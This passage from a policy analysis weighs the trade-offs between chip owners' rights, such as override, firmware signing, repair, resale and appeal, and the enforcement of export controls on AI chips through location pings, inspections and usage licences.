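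Temporary licences to keep running chips during an appeal would be safe to give small owners but not the largest. Over a 90-day appeal, an owner of 1,000 chips would get 90,000 chip-days of work, about a tenth of what Meta used for its Llama 3 training run. An owner of 10,000 chips would get 900,000, slightly more than the whole run used. The law could give large owners a decision within ten days, which would cut the 900,000 chip-days to 100,000.

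### Which combinations can enforce an export rule

| Design or rule | Use | Alteration | Repair | Sale | Enforcement given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner override | Remote parties can't make the owner run particular software | Owner can hide changes but still needs a way to install them | A repaired chip can pass software checks | Buyers can't rely on the seller's attestation | Remote checks of software, but not location pings |
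| Maker and owner both sign the firmware | Owner can refuse new restrictions | Veto only | Little change | Free if the owner's key is removable | Adding locks by update |
| Maker and owner sign separate parts | Any lock in the maker's part remains | Owner controls one part | Owner can fix faults in that part | Free if the owner's key is removable | Little, if the parts are well separated |
| Optional location software | Unrestricted | No change | No change | Unrestricted | Tracking of anyone who doesn't install it |
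| Flexible guarantees with open designs | Limited by rules that can change | Owner can read the enforcement code but not change it | Needs resealing | Depends on the rules | None from openness alone |
| Repair access and approved resealers | Shorter stoppages | No change | Independent repair possible | Repaired chips keep their value | Some risk of false certificates |
| Guaranteed transfer | Buyer can start quickly | No change | Used spares are easier to get | Protected | Open-ended delay of suspicious sales |
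| Expiry with the export rule | Unrestricted afterwards | No change unless the maker also releases its signing key | Replacement chips no longer need licences | Unrestricted afterwards | None |
| Appeal with temporary licences | Continues during the appeal | No change | No change | A refused buyer can challenge the decision | Some computing by owners who were rightly refused |

If a government enforced its export rule only through physical inspections, it could leave every power with the owner, including a full override, because inspectors can count chips regardless of what the chips' software reports. But inspectors need access to foreign sites, and in CSET's simulations inspections were never more cost-effective than pings.

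Pings need a protected identity key and a small piece of firmware that the owner can't remove. The owner could still sign the rest of the firmware, misreport what software the chip runs, hire any repairer for parts that don't hold the key, and sell the chip as long as they give notice. This is enough for a rule like the Chip Security Act, which aims to detect diversion, but it can't stop a chip that has already reached China.

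Stopping the chip would require a usage licence or something similar, and an owner's override or veto could not cover the meter. The owner could still have separately signed firmware, approved resealers, guaranteed transfer and temporary licences during an appeal. These would prevent much of the harm from delays and mistakes, but the owner would still need permission to run the chip. Unlocking chips automatically when the maker's support ends would conflict with any export rule that still covered them.
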